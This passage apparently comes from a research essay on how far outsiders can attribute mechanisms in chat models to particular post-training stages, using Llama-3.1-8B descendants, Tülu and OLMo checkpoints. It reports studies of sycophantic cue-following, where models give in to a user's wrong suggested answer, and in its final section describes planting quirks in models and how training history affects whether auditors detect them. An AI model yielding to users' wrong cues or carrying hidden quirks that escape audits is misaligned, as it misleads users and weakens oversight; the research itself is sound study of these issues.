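where the scores are logits, the raw values that the network turns into probabilities. Replacing the base model's upper layers with the descendant's raises Y by Δ_base when the lower layers come from the base model, and by Δ_own when they come from the descendant. The result is

C = Δ_own − Δ_base

If C is near zero, what the upper layers learned works equally well on the base model's activations. If C is large, what they learned depends on changes in the lower layers.

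| Descendant of Llama-3.1-8B | C |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.46 |
| R1-Distill | 1.39 |
| Meta Instruct | 1.57 |
| Hermes 3 | 1.65 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 1.73 |
| Tülu 3 final | 2.20 |

The value for Meta's model falls between those of Tülu's SFT and DPO checkpoints, but this doesn't show that its training was also intermediate. OpenMath2, R1-Distill and the first Tülu checkpoint all came from SFT, and their values range from −0.54 to 1.39. Zhou uses the comparison to show that the models vary, not to explain why, and doesn't attribute Tülu's increases to the individual stages.

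Zhou's controlled experiment shows how much the data alone can matter. It used SFT in both conditions to train two base models on identical answers in four formats, with the format requested in ordinary words in one condition and by a made-up code in the other. The codes raised C by 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, with an increase in all six pairs of runs. The seven releases differ in C by at most 2.74, although this was measured on different prompts from the experiment's. Unlike the experiment, which varied only how the format was requested, comparing the releases can only distinguish whole recipes.

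Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, come closest to isolating a stage. They add cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that the answer is B when it isn't, and measure susceptibility, which is how much the cue raises the probability of the wrong option. Susceptibility rose from the DPO checkpoint to the final RL checkpoint in 12 of 13 tests on Tülu 3 and OLMo 2.

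The study also ran the 8B Tülu and 7B OLMo checkpoints with each other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For cues that suggest an answer, this moved each checkpoint's susceptibility 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. The results therefore show when the change occurred, and partly where in the model, for two pipelines from the same institute. Attributing the change to RL as a method would require a comparison run, such as SFT on the same problems.

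The results also show why a stage's effect in one recipe may reveal little about another recipe. Tülu's RL stage raised susceptibility by 0.075 on one set of cues and 0.050 on another. On the same sets, Meta's Instruct model was 0.15 and 0.16 less susceptible than the final Tülu model. The gap between recipes is two to three times the RL stage's effect, so we can't infer from a model's susceptibility whether it had an RL stage.

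### A scale of claims

Claims about a secret recipe range from modest to very strong:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The mechanism changed somewhere in post-training | The same interventions on the base and chat models, in comparable prompt formats, with a change too large to be chance |
| The change is consistent with stage X | The evidence above, reason to believe the recipe included X, and a known recipe in which X has a similar effect |
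| X can produce the mechanism from this base | A run of X on the same base model, a control run, and interventions showing that the same components do the work |
| X did produce it in this release | The developer's checkpoints from before and after X, and a rerun without X if the claim is that X was necessary |

These claims don't have a strict order. DPO may be able to produce a mechanism from a given base model even though the developer never used DPO. A change is also usually consistent with several stages, so a paper that names one of them should name the others.

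An outsider can sometimes support the strongest claim without intermediate checkpoints. For example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B was made by applying SFT to Llama-3.1-8B, with no RL stage afterwards. Any mechanism it has that the base model lacks must therefore come from that SFT, although this doesn't show whether the objective or the data was responsible.

*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) is a good example of limiting a claim to what the evidence supports. It finds that the Instruct version of LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked tokens, usually classifies text better than the base version, but it says the public documentation isn't detailed enough to attribute the difference to any part of the recipe. A second model family shows the same pattern, but the paper doesn't infer that the same mechanism produces it.

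Chen and colleagues claim that post-training amplified the attention heads that carry a user's opinion in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their interventions on both models support the first claim in the table, though the doubt about prompt format remains. Gupta and colleagues show how much the format can matter. In plain text, the base model gave in to cues on 75% of questions and Meta's chat model on 58%. In the chat format, the figures were 0% and 48%, partly because the base model can hardly answer questions in that format. Post-training therefore seems to reduce the behaviour in plain text but create it in the chat format.

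Either SFT or DPO could have produced the change, since Meta used both. The rise in susceptibility at Tülu's RL stage isn't relevant to this change, because Meta's recipe had no corresponding stage.

Some evidence also suggests that SFT can activate these heads from this base. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. On questions where Meta's model gives in, the new models gave in 86% to 94% of the time in the chat format, compared with 80% for Tülu's SFT checkpoint. Resetting eight heads previously identified in Meta's model reversed 54% to 73% of these changed answers, while resetting random heads reversed at most 3%, so SFT can bring out cue-following that runs largely through the same heads. The experiment didn't test whether SFT strengthens the opinion heads by the amount Chen and colleagues measured, and nothing shows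 that Meta's SFT or DPO was responsible.

### Does the stage matter once the mechanism is clear?

Someone who understands a mechanism and only needs to monitor, steer or repair a fixed model often doesn't need to know which stage produced it. Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma 2 2B's attention to a suggested answer to a tenth of its normal level, which removed 75% of the wrong answers that the suggestion had added. They didn't need to know how Google trained the model to do this. The repair also removed 76% of the accuracy that correct suggestions add, which is a serious flaw, but knowing the stage wouldn't fix it.

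The reply is much weaker for someone training the next model. A developer who blames sycophancy on preference data might spend months filtering it. But 200 coding examples were enough to make the Llama base model follow cues about as often as Tülu's SFT checkpoint, so the filtering might do little to reduce sycophancy. We also need to know the cause to predict whether a model with another recipe will have the same mechanism, or to decide whether a developer's choice of reward caused a harmful trait.

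Training history can even affect whether researchers find the mechanism. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) plants the same quirk in small models in different ways, for example by mixing the relevant data into an ordinary DPO stage or by adding it afterwards, and concludes that how well interpretability tools work on the quirk depends strongly on the training method. An auditor who has tested a tool only on quirks added afterwards may therefore misjudge how well it works on a commercial release. The paper can also compare each model with a sibling that had similar post-training without the quirk. No such sibling is available when the recipe is secret, so an auditor who compares the chat model with its base has to separate the quirk from everything else that post-training changed.
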